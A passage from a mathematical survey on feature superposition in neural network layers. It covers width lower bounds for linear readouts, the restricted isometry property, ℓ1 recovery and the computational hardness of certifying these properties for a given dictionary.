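There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is less than m² exp(−dμ²/2). To keep this below a failure probability p with μ = ε/k, it is enough to have

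d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/p)).

If the draw succeeds, kμ is at most ε and the guarantee covers every k-sparse input. Only the choice of dictionary is random, and we can check whether a particular draw succeeded by computing the overlaps.

The required width depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, so for fixed k and ε the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. Garg and colleagues take this as support for the idea that networks can store features in superposition and still read them linearly. But the constants are large. In the running example, 2k²/ε² is 8,192. With a failure probability of 1 percent, the bracket is 26.8 and the required width is about 220,000, whereas a layer of 65,536 dimensions could give every feature its own dimension, with no interference. Even if the draw only has to succeed with some positive probability, the formula requires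 about 182,000 dimensions.

Using exact row sums would reduce this figure to about 65,000 dimensions. The largest row sum for random directions is about 2.0 at a width of 4,096 and shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so it reaches 0.5 at 16 times that width. That is still about one dimension per feature. Mutually unbiased bases meet the same requirement in 4,096 dimensions, so most of the 220,000 dimensions are needed only because the directions are random.

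### The lower bound for every dictionary and readout

The lower bound applies to any A and B, including strongly correlated ones. Suppose all reading errors stay below ε, and let C = BᵀA be the m-by-m table of inner products between readout vectors and feature directions. Call an off-diagonal entry large if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. Garg and colleagues then prove the bound as follows.

1. No row contains 2k large entries. If row i did, at least k of them would have the same sign. Setting those k features to 1 and leaving feature i inactive would give a reading error above k × ε/k = ε.
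2. The rank of C is at most d. Its diagonal entries are above 1 − ε, because each feature must read correctly when it is active alone.
3. A theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003 concerns n-by-n matrices with ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than η in absolute value, where η lies between 1/√n and 1/2. Such a matrix has rank at least a constant times log n/(η² log(1/η)). After scaling the rows of C, the relevant η is ε/((1 − ε)k). If d is below Alon's bound, C must have a large entry somewhere.
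4. A single large entry does no harm, so the proof applies the theorem to many smaller tables. Choose any r = m/(4k + 1) features and keep only their rows and columns. The rank is still at most d. If d is below Alon's bound for matrices of size r, every group of r features contains a pair with a large entry between them.
5. Draw a graph with one point per feature, and connect two features if either one's readout has a large entry for the other. By step 4, no r points are entirely unconnected. Turán's theorem, which limits how many edges a graph can have without containing a fully connected group of a given size, then implies that this graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 edges. For the chosen r this equals 2km.
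6. Each edge comes from at least one large entry, and there are only m rows. By the pigeonhole principle some row has at least 2k large entries, which contradicts step 1.

So d cannot be below Alon's bound for matrices of size r. Putting in η and r gives the order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

The factor k² comes from step 4. Alon's theorem applied to the whole table would give only one interfering pair. A single overlap must be much larger than ε/k to exceed the tolerance by itself, and ruling out such an overlap requires a width of only order log m. The graph argument uses the many pairs with small overlaps to show that one readout receives interference from many features at once.

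Alon's theorem also explains the log k in the denominator. The trace-and-rank argument behind the Welch bound shows that a matrix of this kind has rank at least n/(1 + (n − 1)η²). This lower bound stops growing near 1/η², however large n becomes. Alon raises every entry to a power p. The diagonal stays at 1 and the other entries shrink to at most η^p, while the rank rises from d to at most the binomial coefficient C(d + p − 1, p). Alon chooses p so that η^p is about 1/√n, and the trace-and-rank argument then shows that the new rank is at least about n/2. Solving for d gives a bound that grows with log n and has log(1/η) in the denominator, because a smaller η needs a lower power.

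### A limit with explicit constants

The theorem of Garg and colleagues gives no number for the running example, because Alon's constant is unspecified and the example does not meet the theorem's condition, ε > √5·k^(3/2)/√m. With 32 active features and a tolerance of 0.5, the condition requires more than 655,360 features, ten times as many as the example has. With the example's 65,536 features and the same tolerance, it holds for at most 14 active features.

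Borobia and colleagues prove that the lower bound on the total in the Welch derivation still holds for any readouts scaled so that ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ = 1. The squared off-diagonal entries of BᵀA add up to at least m(m − d)/d, so in at least one row they add up to at least (m − d)/d, which is 15 in the running example.

Let R be the sum of the k largest absolute entries in that row, which is the exact worst error of its reading. The squares of those k entries add up to at most R². None of the remaining m − 1 − k entries can exceed R/k, so their squares add up to at most (m − 1 − k)R²/k². Hence

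(m − d)/d ≤ R²(1 + (m − 1 − k)/k²).

For 33 active features this gives R ≥ 0.495, and for 34 it gives R ≥ 0.510. Rescaling the readout does not help, because a smaller scale reduces the interference but makes an active feature read too low. Both errors can stay below 0.5 only if the bounds R for k and for k − 1 active features add up to less than 1, and at k = 34 they add up to at least 1.005.

In a layer of width 4,096 with 65,536 features, no combination of dictionary and linear readout can keep every error below 0.5 with 34 active features. A coherence certificate can cover at most 33, and mutually unbiased bases allow one that covers 31. In general, if m is much larger than k²/ε², the inequality requires d to be at least about k²/ε². This quadratic growth in width is unavoidable for linear readouts, and with well-arranged directions, a coherence certificate requires almost no additional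 width.

### Biases, thresholds and activation functions

A neuron usually adds a constant, its bias, to the inner product and then applies a nonlinear activation function. Garg and colleagues show that these steps do not remove the quadratic width requirement. They consider on-off features and require only that some threshold on each linear readout separate the inputs that contain the feature from those that do not, so the readout's values may be far from 0 and 1.

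The proof rescales each readout so that its feature, active alone, reads 1. The threshold must then be below 1. If k other features each have an overlap above 1/k with the readout, activating them together pushes the reading above 1 even though the readout's own feature is absent, which causes a false alarm. The rest of the proof uses Alon's and Turán's theorems as before, with 1/k in place of ε/k, and gives the same order, (k²/log k) log(m/k). Garg and colleagues state this result for k below √m, but the step that uses Alon's theorem needs m to be above roughly 4k³.

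Applying an increasing activation function to a linear reading does not help a threshold separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it. If the function's outputs are higher on all inputs with the feature than on all inputs without it, the linear readings must already be higher too. The same holds for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, when a positive output is supposed to signal the feature. Vompa concludes that the limits of linear readouts still apply to standard sparse autoencoders, whose encoders make a single pass of this kind, but not to decoders that refine their estimates over several rounds.

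Thresholds can still raise the limit on active features by a constant factor. A threshold, like other readouts for on-off features, works only if the largest positive interference and the largest negative interference add up to less than 1. Together with the inequality for R, this condition rules out 70 or more active features in the running example, while requiring accurate numerical readings rules out 34 or more.

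Some real dictionaries exceed the limit. The autoencoders described earlier, with 131,072 features for the instruction-tuned Llama model of width 4,096, allowed up to 256 active features. At 256, R is at least 3.2, so any dictionary of this size has at least one feature that no threshold on a linear readout can identify correctly on all inputs with up to 256 active features.

The limit can be lower still for particular dictionaries. For each of their 40 published matrices, Borobia and colleagues calculated a number of active features at which at least one feature is certain to have no working linear readout, whatever the threshold. These numbers ranged from 13 to 45, and each was 4 to 40 lower than for a random dictionary of the same shape. Some of the matrices had the same shape as the running example, with 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

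### When the quadratic guarantee is worth having

The following widths all refer to the running example, with 65,536 features, 32 of them active, and an error of 0.5.

| Arrangement | Width |
|---|---|
| Any dictionary with any linear readout | at least about 3,700 |
| Any dictionary that passes the test kμ < ε | at least 3,856 |
| Mutually unbiased bases (error exactly 0.5) | 4,096 |
| Random directions, checked with row sums | about 65,000 |
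| One dimension per feature | 65,536 |
| Random directions, by the formula of Garg and colleagues | about 220,000 |

A uniform guarantee for k active features out of m saves width only if k² is small compared with m. With random directions, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 percent failure probability, the formula of Garg and colleagues gives a width of about 214k² dimensions for 65,536 features. This is less than one dimension per feature only if k is at most 17. With 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee covers at most 4 active features.

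The same guarantee takes fewer dimensions per feature as the dictionary grows, because the required width grows only with the logarithm of m. With 32 active features, the random construction needs fewer dimensions than features only when the dictionary has more than about 241,000 features. With ten million features it needs about 302,000 dimensions, or one for every 33 features. Well-arranged directions require far fewer dimensions than random ones. The full set of mutually unbiased bases provides 8.4 million directions in 4,096 dimensions, with the same worst-case errors as the 16 bases used above.

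A layer's designer can choose such an arrangement, but a proof about a trained network has to use the directions that training produced. For random directions, Vompa's formula gives only about 4,200 dimensions for a fixed-set guarantee at the same tolerance and failure probability. The additional width is needed to cover inputs on which many small overlaps with one readout add up. It is justified if someone could choose inputs to cause errors, or if a single misreading would be so serious that a low failure rate is not enough.

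## What the restricted isometry property proves about interference

In the bounds so far, the width needed to cover every k-sparse input grows with the square of k. Compressed sensing also has theorems in which the width grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor, and many of them rest on the restricted isometry constant δₖ. Results based on δₖ show that a much narrower layer can hold the features in a form that nonlinear methods recover exactly. They do not reduce the width a linear readout needs, but they limit how many features it can get wrong at once.

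### The eigenvalues of every block

For an active set S with k members, the overlaps among its features form a k-by-k block G_S of the overlap matrix G = AᵀA. For an input x with this active set, the squared length of the activations is xᵀG_S x. This lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of G_S, each multiplied by the squared length of x. The constant δₖ is therefore the greatest distance from 1 of any eigenvalue of any such k-by-k block. Equivalently, multiplying a vector by G_S − I gives a vector at most δₖ times as long.

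Since feature directions have length 1, δ₁ is 0. The coherence equals δ₂, because a 2-by-2 block with an overlap of t has eigenvalues 1 + t and 1 − t. For the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, δ₂ is 1/2. Their full 3-by-3 block has eigenvalues 0, 3/2 and 3/2, so δ₃ is 1. The eigenvalue 0 arises because the three directions cancel when all three features have the same value.

A random dictionary typically has δₖ below a chosen δ when its width d is of order k log(m/k)/δ². Bandeira and colleagues prove this in their textbook for independent normal entries and δ = 1/4. For one block chosen in advance, the probability that some eigenvalue is further than δ from 1 falls exponentially with dδ². There are at most (em/k)ᵏ blocks, so all their eigenvalues are likely to be within δ of 1 once dδ² is a large enough multiple of k log(m/k).

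Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme principal minors of Wishart and deformed GOE matrices*, found the exact threshold for normal entries when k stays fixed and the number of features grows. The constant δₖ is almost certainly below δ if

d > 2k ln m/(δ − ln(1 + δ)),

and almost certainly above it if d is smaller by any fixed proportion. For small δ the right-hand side is about 4k ln m/δ². With 32 active features and 65,536 features in all, the formula is only a rough guide. At a width of 4,096 it puts δ₃₂ at about 0.71.

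### Gershgorin's bound

It is much harder to bound δₖ for one given dictionary than to prove that most random ones have a small δₖ. The cheap way to do it is Gershgorin's circle theorem, which uses only the sizes of the overlaps. Let v be an eigenvector of G_S with eigenvalue λ, and let vᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. Row i of the equation G_S v = λv says that

(λ − 1)vᵢ = Σ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩vⱼ,

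where the sum runs over the other k − 1 members of S. No |vⱼ| exceeds |vᵢ|, so dividing by vᵢ gives

|λ − 1| ≤ Σ |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| ≤ (k − 1)μ.

Because this holds for every eigenvalue of every block, δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ. The middle expression sums k − 1 overlaps from one row, so the cumulative coherence μ₁(k − 1) is a tighter upper bound on δₖ.

For the 16 mutually unbiased bases in 4,096 dimensions, Gershgorin's bound gives δ₃₂ ≤ 31/64, or about 0.48. For random directions in the same number of dimensions, even the version that uses cumulative coherence gives nearly 2, while the formula of Dong and colleagues gives an estimate of 0.71. Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues explain in *The Road to Deterministic Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property* that Gershgorin's bound misses cancellations between overlaps of opposite sign. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the Welch bound implies that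 Gershgorin's bound can show δₖ < 1 only for k up to about √d.

The property does sometimes fail near that point. Suppose two of the mutually unbiased bases are the standard basis and the Hadamard basis, whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64. We can then choose 64 features from each basis so that setting either group to 1 produces exactly the same activations. No decoder can distinguish these two inputs, so this dictionary cannot support 64 active features, despite its low coherence.

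*Explicit restricted isometries with $k=m^{2/3-o(1)}$* (Kümmerle and Mixon, 2026), which writes m for the width d, proves that arguments based only on the absolute values of the overlaps can reach a sparsity of about d^(2/3) and no further, and constructs dictionaries that reach this limit. The limit was commonly thought to be √d. The overlaps in these dictionaries have two sizes, roughly d^(−1/3) and d^(−2/3). Gershgorin's theorem bounds the effect of the small ones. The large ones are spread out so that any s features have at most about s^(3/2) large overlaps among them, which limits their effect on the eigenvalues. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the main theorem in one attempt, and the proof has been formalized in Lean. The argument relies on the special arrangement of the directions, so it does not provide a fast test for trained weights.

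### From eigenvalues to reading errors

Let x be an input with active set S, and let U be any set of features that contains S. If we read out each feature with its own direction, the errors of the readings in U are the entries of (G_U − I)x. So the sum of their squares is at most δ²‖x‖², where δ is the restricted isometry constant for sets of size |U|.

For the reading of one inactive feature i, let U consist of S and i. This set has at most k + 1 members, so

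|⟨aᵢ, Ax⟩| ≤ δₖ₊₁‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. If the values lie between −1 and 1, that length is at most √k, and the error is at most √k·δₖ₊₁.

Forcing this below ε requires δₖ₊₁ to be less than ε/√k. With that value in place of δ, the width k log(m/k)/δ² becomes

k² log(m/k)/ε²,

which is quadratic in k again. In the running example, the formula of Dong and colleagues gives about 198,000 dimensions, in the same range as the 182,000 to 220,000 that came from bounding every pair of random directions. At the actual width of 4,096, the estimate of √k·δₖ₊₁ is about 4.1. The true worst error is 2.0, and the plain coherence bound of 3.1 comes closer to it.

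The factor √k appears because the property limits the sum of the squared overlaps, while interference depends on the sum of the overlaps. If k overlaps each have size δ/√k, their squares sum to δ², but the overlaps sum to √k·δ.

This loss occurs in the dictionaries of Kümmerle and Mixon. Their proofs imply that at least one direction overlaps with more than k others by about d^(−1/3) each. With k close to d^(2/3), an input that activates k of those features with matching signs shifts the reading by roughly d^(1/3). This error grows without limit as the width increases, even though δₖ tends to zero. No other linear readout would bring the width down to order k, because the lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies to every linear readout.

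### Exact recovery by ℓ1-minimisation

The property is much more useful when the decoder can be nonlinear. Suppose two k-sparse inputs x and x′ produce the same activations. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero values, and the dictionary maps it to zero. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, the dictionary cannot map any nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, so x and x′ must be equal. The activations therefore determine every feature value exactly.

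Finding those values by searching for the sparsest explanation is NP-hard in general. ℓ1-minimisation, also called basis pursuit, replaces this search with a linear program. Among all vectors z with Az equal to the activations, it picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Bandeira and colleagues prove that this recovers every k-sparse x exactly if δ₂ₖ < 1/3.

1. Suppose that the method returns some z other than x, and let h = z − x. Then Ah = 0. The absolute values of z add up to no more than those of x, which is possible only if at least half of the total absolute value of h falls on the active set.
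2. Sort the entries of h by size and cut them into groups of k, with h₀ the group of the largest entries, h₁ the next group, and so on. Since Ah = 0, the squared length of Ah₀ is a sum of inner products between Ah₀ and the vectors −Ahⱼ. Each of these is at most δ₂ₖ‖h₀‖‖hⱼ‖, because the two groups have no features in common. The squared length of Ah₀ is also at least (1 − δ₂ₖ)‖h₀‖². Hence ‖h₀‖ is at most δ₂ₖ/(1 − δ₂ₖ) times the sum of the other lengths ‖hⱼ‖.
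3. No entry in a group exceeds the average absolute value in the group before it. The lengths ‖hⱼ‖ therefore add up to at most T/√k, where T is the total absolute value of h. The k entries of h₀ have a total absolute value of at most √k‖h₀‖, which is then at most T·δ₂ₖ/(1 − δ₂ₖ). If δ₂ₖ < 1/3, this is less than T/2, so no k features can carry half of the total. That contradicts the first step.

The guarantee holds for every k-sparse combination of features, with values of any size. Cai and Zhang later weakened the condition to δ₂ₖ < 1/√2, or about 0.707. Dong and colleagues combine this condition with their threshold and find that a width of about 23.2·k ln m is enough for a random dictionary, which is about 8,200 dimensions in the running example. At the actual width of 4,096, the same formula allows about 15 active features, compared with 6 for linear readings accurate to within 0.5.

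For dictionaries with low coherence, a recovery condition that doesn't use δ₂ₖ can cover more active features. For the mutually unbiased bases, Gershgorin's bound proves δ₂ₖ < 1/√2 only up to k = 23 active features, while Tropp's condition μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1 holds up to k = 32, where the left side is 63/64. So with that dictionary, ℓ1-minimisation recovers every 32-sparse input exactly from 4,096 dimensions.

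Exact recovery assumes that the activations equal Ax. If they equal Ax + r, and the length of r is at most η, the method can look for the smallest sum of absolute values among vectors z for which Az is within η of the activations. Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues quote a theorem that the resulting error has length at most Cη when δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.414, with C depending only on δ₂ₖ. In the standard proof,

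C = 4√(1 + δ₂ₖ)/(1 − (1 + √2)δ₂ₖ).

For δ₂ₖ = 0.1, this factor is about 5.5. If r, the part that the dictionary misses, has length 0.3, the bound on the error is about 1.7, whereas r adds at most 0.3 to a linear reading. ℓ1-minimisation removes the interference, but this bound guarantees errors below 0.5 only if r is shorter than about 0.09.

### How many features a linear readout can misread

This theorem does not apply to a linear readout, but the restricted isometry property still limits the readout's errors. We say a feature is misread if its reading is off by more than ε, and we assume ε > δ₂ₖ.

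Start with the active set and add misread inactive features to it, stopping when all of them are in or when k have been added. The resulting set U has at most 2k members. The squared errors in U add up to at most δ₂ₖ²‖x‖², which is at most δ₂ₖ²k for values between −1 and 1. Each misread feature contributes more than ε² to that sum, so U contains fewer than

δ₂ₖ²·k/ε²

misread features. Since ε exceeds δ₂ₖ, this number is below k. The process therefore stopped before adding k features, which means that U contains every misread inactive feature. The bound holds for every active set and counts misread active features too.

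With δ₂ₖ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the bound implies that fewer than 0.04k of the 65,536 readings can be off by more than 0.5 when k features are active. No reading can be off by that much with 25 or fewer active features, at most one can with 32, and at most three can with 100.

A constant of 0.1 is demanding, however. The following widths come from the formula of Dong and colleagues for random dictionaries with 65,536 features.

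| Guarantee for every input with up to 32 active features | Condition | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-minimisation recovers all values exactly | δ₆₄ < 0.707 | 8,200 |
| Linear readouts misread at most 20 features | δ₆₄ ≤ 0.4 | 22,000 |
| Linear readouts misread no features | δ₃₃ ≤ 0.088 | 198,000 |
| Linear readouts misread at most 1 feature | δ₆₄ ≤ 0.1 | 303,000 |

In the last row, the weaker conclusion needs more width than ruling out all misreadings, because its condition applies to blocks of 64 features instead of 33. A constant of 0.1 saves width only above about 50 active features. With 100 active features, it needs about half the width required to rule out all misreadings, and with 1,000, about a nineteenth. Even so, with 100 active features, the required width is smaller than the number of features only if the dictionary contains more than about 1.2 million features.

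### When a proof can use these results

Whether a few misread features matter depends on what the network does with the readings. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and the network lists a feature as active when its reading is above 0.5. If δ₆₄ is at most 0.1, the list has at most one mistake on any input with up to 32 active features. A later step that checks whether at least 10 of 20 related features are active can then be wrong only when the true count is 9 or 10.

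The restricted isometry property also bounds the error in an average of readings. For any k features, active or not, the squared reading errors add up to at most δ₂ₖ²k, so the average of the k readings is off by at most δ₂ₖ. If δ₆₄ is 0.1, a neuron that averages 32 readings receives an error of at most 0.1, even if one reading is badly wrong.

The count helps little when one particular feature matters, such as a sign that a request is dangerous. Even if only one feature is misread, it could be that one, and someone who controls the input might be able to choose an active set that causes the misreading. The count also leaves out errors smaller than ε, and a neuron that adds up thousands of readings without a threshold can accumulate many of these errors.

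The result on ℓ1-minimisation proves that the activations contain the feature values and that an outside program can extract them. A monitor could run the linear program on a layer's activations, and the guarantee would hold provided that the dictionary satisfies the condition and accounts for nearly all of the activations. An ordinary layer does not solve a linear program, so it can compute the wrong value for a feature that the monitor would recover exactly. Shi and colleagues treat a linear map followed by a ReLU as a separate class of decoder, with no general width bound, because its accuracy depends on which inputs occur. With three directions in the plane, for instance, a ReLU recovers any single positive feature exactly but fails when all three are equally active.

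Iterative hard thresholding can sometimes replace full ℓ1-minimisation. It starts from an estimate of zero and repeats the same round. Each round subtracts the activations that the current estimate would produce from the observed activations, takes the dot product of the remainder with each feature direction, adds these readings to the estimate, and keeps only the k values largest in magnitude. The readings introduce an error of at most δ₃ₖ times the previous one, and keeping only k values at most doubles that error. With δ₃ₖ = 0.1, each round shrinks the error at least fivefold. For 32 active features with values between −1 and 1, the length of the error falls from at most 5.7 to at most 1.2 and then 0.23, so two rounds bring every value within the tolerance of 0.5.

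A proof about an existing network can use such a result only if the network's own weights carry out the extra rounds. Otherwise, the proof has to bound the readings that the next layer takes.

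## Checking the restricted isometry property of a given matrix

Every result based on δₖ assumes something about the dictionary. For example, ℓ1-minimisation recovers 32 active features exactly if δ₆₄ is below 0.707. Most random dictionaries satisfy this condition if they are wide enough, but a proof about a network must show that the network's own weights satisfy it. Checking this directly from the definition of δₖ requires computing the eigenvalues of every k-by-k block of the overlap matrix. With 65,536 features, there are about 10²¹⁹ 64-by-64 blocks.

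Refuting the premise can be easy, because one bad block is enough. For example, if two directions have an overlap of 0.9, then δ₂ is at least 0.9, and so is δ₆₄, which cannot be smaller than δ₂. Confirming the premise requires showing that no block is bad.

### Exact computation

An algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

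Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) proved in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* that computing δₖ is NP-hard. If k feature directions are linearly dependent, some combination of those features produces zero activations, so one of the blocks has an eigenvalue of 0 and δₖ is at least 1. In their proof, they showed that finding small dependent sets is as hard as finding cliques in a graph, which are groups of points that all share edges with one another.

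The translation gives the matrix one column for each edge and one row for each point, with a 1 wherever an edge meets a point. A clique of q points contains q(q − 1)/2 edges, and the columns for those edges are nonzero in only q of these rows. The proof then adds q(q − 1)/2 − q − 1 further rows. The clique's columns are now nonzero in only q(q − 1)/2 − 1 rows, one fewer than the number of columns, so they must be linearly dependent. The added rows contain powers of very large numbers, chosen so that no other set of q(q − 1)/2 or fewer columns is dependent.

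*Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) proved that deciding whether δₖ is below a given value is also NP-hard, a result Tillmann and Pfetsch found independently. The argument uses matrices with integer entries. If no k columns are dependent, the determinant of every block is a positive integer, so it is at least 1. This keeps the smallest eigenvalue above a tiny positive number, so a test with δ just below 1 would reveal whether a dependent set exists.

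The δ in this argument is so close to 1 that, for a matrix the size of the running example, 1 − δ would begin with more than 400 million zeros after the decimal point. Recovery theorems need values such as 0.707 or 0.1, and this proof does not establish whether those are easier to test.

### Approximate certification

An approximate test could still be useful if it accepted dictionaries that clearly have the property, rejected those that clearly lack it, and gave either answer in between. Weed (2018), in *Approximately Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, proved that even this is NP-hard. For every δ between 0 and 1, there are constants λ₁ and λ₂ above 1 for which no polynomial-time algorithm can separate two kinds of matrix, unless P = NP. The first kind has a restricted isometry constant of at most δ for sets of k columns, and the second has a constant above λ₂δ for sets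 of only k/λ₁ columns.

Weed's proof starts from a logic puzzle in which each clause lists up to three variables and requires exactly one of them to be true. It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies every clause from puzzles where every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of them. Weed turns each puzzle into a matrix that shrinks some sparse vector noticeably more when a satisfying assignment exists. The result rules out a fast algorithm that computes δₖ to within a factor λ₂ on every matrix, but λ₂ may be only slightly larger than 1, so a fast algorithm that was always accurate to within a factor of 2 would not contradict it.

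Natarajan and Wu (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property*, also rule out such rough estimates, but they need a stronger assumption, the small-set expansion hypothesis. It concerns graphs in which every point has the same number of neighbours. The expansion of a small set of points is the fraction of its edge ends that lead out of the set. Under the hypothesis, for every ε > 0 there is a set size, as a fraction of the graph, for which it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where some set of that size has expansion at most ε from graphs where every set up to that size has expansion at least 1 − ε.

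The graph gives a dictionary with one feature for each point. Two features have an overlap of −1/g if their points are neighbours and 0 otherwise, where g is the number of neighbours each point has. When every feature in a set is active with value 1, the dictionary multiplies the input's squared length by the set's expansion. A small set with few outgoing edges therefore gives a sparse input that the dictionary nearly cancels. Natarajan and Wu also prove the converse, that a sparse input which the dictionary shrinks substantially leads to a small set with low expansion.

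They conclude that, for any small δ and any large constant C, no fast algorithm can distinguish matrices whose restricted isometry constant is below δ for sets of k from matrices whose constant exceeds 1 − δ for sets of k/C, if the hypothesis holds and P ≠ NP. Even telling an excellent dictionary from a nearly useless one would then be infeasible in general.

### The status of the small-set expansion hypothesis

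In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is closely related to this hypothesis. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the theorem states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all constraints can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a Lean certificate.

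The new theorem does not settle the small-set expansion hypothesis, which is known to imply the Unique Games Conjecture but not to follow from it. Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani (2010) recall this implication in *Reductions Between Expansion Problems*, and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to a version of the conjecture restricted to puzzles whose underlying graphs satisfy a mild expansion condition. The new theorem therefore confirms a consequence of the hypothesis, and means that the hypothesis can no longer be refuted by disproving the conjecture.

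Researchers still treated small-set expansion as an assumption in November 2026, and no title in the catalogue mentions it. Luo, Wang and colleagues assume it in *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2026) to show that their algorithms are close to the best possible, and *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) uses it for a hardness result about spanning trees. Natarajan and Wu's result therefore still depends on this assumption, while Weed's needs only P ≠ NP.

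### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems show that no fast algorithm works on every matrix, but a particular dictionary may still be easy to check. The mutually unbiased bases are easy to check, for example, because the bound δ₃₂ ≤ 0.48 follows from their overlaps alone.

The hard matrices also differ from a layer's dictionary in the fraction of features that are active. In Weed's main construction, the sparse vectors have about two-thirds of their entries nonzero. In Natarajan and Wu's construction, the sets contain a fixed fraction of the graph's vertices. The running example has 32 active features out of 65,536, or one in 2,048.

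NP-hardness alone does not imply exponential running time. To draw that conclusion, computer scientists used to rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about 3SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, that is stronger than P ≠ NP. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites an OpenAI proof from October 2026 that this hypothesis is false. Estimating how long it actually takes to certify a dictionary requires studying the problem more closely.

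### Hiding a sparse vector in a random matrix

In *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*, Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020) study how long certification takes for random matrices with normal entries. They require a certifier to accept most of these random matrices and never to accept a matrix without the property.

Their evidence that the task is hard comes from planting a bad vector in an otherwise random matrix.

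1. Choose a random vector x with at most k nonzero entries, all equal in size and with random signs. Then draw the matrix's rows at random, but with most of their component along x removed. The matrix shrinks x so much that it lacks the restricted isometry property.
2. Any valid certifier must reject this matrix, while it accepts most matrices without a planted vector. The certifier can therefore tell the two kinds apart.
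3. If telling them apart takes a long time, so does certification.

Comparing sizes suggests how long the search should take. The planted vector changes each overlap among its k features by about 1/k, whereas overlaps between random directions vary by about 1/√d. If k is much smaller than √d, the change is visible in the table of pairs. If k is much larger, no single pair is enough to detect the vector, and the search has to examine several of its features together. For r of them, planting shifts an eigenvalue of their block by about r/k, while the eigenvalues of random blocks vary by about √(r/d), ignoring logarithms. The shift is therefore detectable only when r exceeds about k²/d, and there are roughly m^(k²/d) sets of that size to search.

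Ding and colleagues support this estimate by proving that no test that evaluates a polynomial in the matrix entries can reliably distinguish planted matrices from random ones if the polynomial's degree is well below k²/d. Evaluating a polynomial of degree D takes time about m^D. For many similar problems, low-degree polynomials do as well as the best known algorithms, which has led to the conjecture that they do so in general. If the conjecture holds here, certification takes time m^(k²/d), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

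The conjecture is informal, and Ding and colleagues note that proving it would also prove P ≠ NP. Even without the conjecture, their theorem rules out a large class of methods, including most of those that look for an unusual eigenvalue in a matrix built from the data. Earlier work by Wang, Berthet and Plan had suggested a running time of only about m^(log m), and only for δ tending to zero. The newer result applies to every fixed δ between 0 and 1, including the values used in recovery theorems.

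### What the formula gives at a width of 4,096

Exact recovery of 32 active features needs a bound on δ₆₄, so the relevant k is 64. The exponent k²/d is then 4,096/4,096 = 1, and the formula gives a time of order m. For 100 active features, k is 200 and the exponent is 40,000/4,096, or about 9.8.

| Size of block, k | Exponent k²/d | m^(k²/d) | Enumeration, m^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | about 7 × 10⁴ | about 10³⁰⁸ |
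| 200 | 9.8 | about 10⁴⁷ | about 10⁹⁶³ |

These figures show how steeply the amount of computation rises, but they are not running times. The formula omits logarithmic factors in the exponent, and ln m is about 11 here, so the true exponent at k = 64 could be far above 1. Random directions also lack the property at this width, so there would be nothing to certify. The formula of Dong and colleagues, a rough guide at these sizes, gives a δ₆₄ of about 1.1 and a δ₂₀₀ above 2.

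A more practical question is how much wider the layer must be before certification becomes feasible. The best known method, which Koiran and Zouzias call the lazy algorithm, examines every block of some smaller size r and uses the inequality

δₖ ≤ δᵣ(k − 1)/(r − 1).

This inequality follows from averaging. For an input with k active features, we sum the interference terms within every set of r of those features. Each pair of features appears in the same number of sets, so the total is a fixed multiple of the interference on the whole input, and δᵣ bounds the interference within each set. With r = 2, the inequality becomes Gershgorin's bound (k − 1)μ. Larger r gives a tighter bound because δᵣ for random directions grows only roughly as √r.

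The approximate widths below are for certifying that 65,536 random directions have δ₆₄ < 0.707. They follow from this inequality and the earlier formulas for random dictionaries.

| Blocks examined | Number of blocks | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 2 × 10⁹ | 350,000 |
| Sets of 3 | 5 × 10¹³ | 180,000 |
| Sets of 7 | 10³⁰ | 61,000 |
| Sets of 28 | 2 × 10¹⁰⁵ | 16,000 |
| Sets of 64 | 10²¹⁹ | 8,200 |

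Cumulative coherence does better than coherence with the same table of pairs, but it still needs a width of about 110,000, when 65,536 dimensions would be enough to give each feature its own. To certify random directions in fewer than 65,536 dimensions, the lazy algorithm has to examine about 10³⁰ blocks. Evidence from Ding and colleagues suggests that no known technique will do fundamentally better on random directions, though their proof relies on normally distributed entries and does not carry over to trained weights.

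### Semidefinite and linear programs

Optimization offers certificates that avoid enumeration and apply to any matrix. Alexandre d'Aspremont, Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues developed one kind based on semidefinite programming, which optimizes over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. To bound the largest eigenvalue of any k-by-k block of G, choose a symmetric matrix U whose entries are at most ρ in absolute value. For every vector x of length 1 with at most k nonzero entries,

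xᵀGx = xᵀ(G + U)x − xᵀUx ≤ λ_max(G + U) + kρ,

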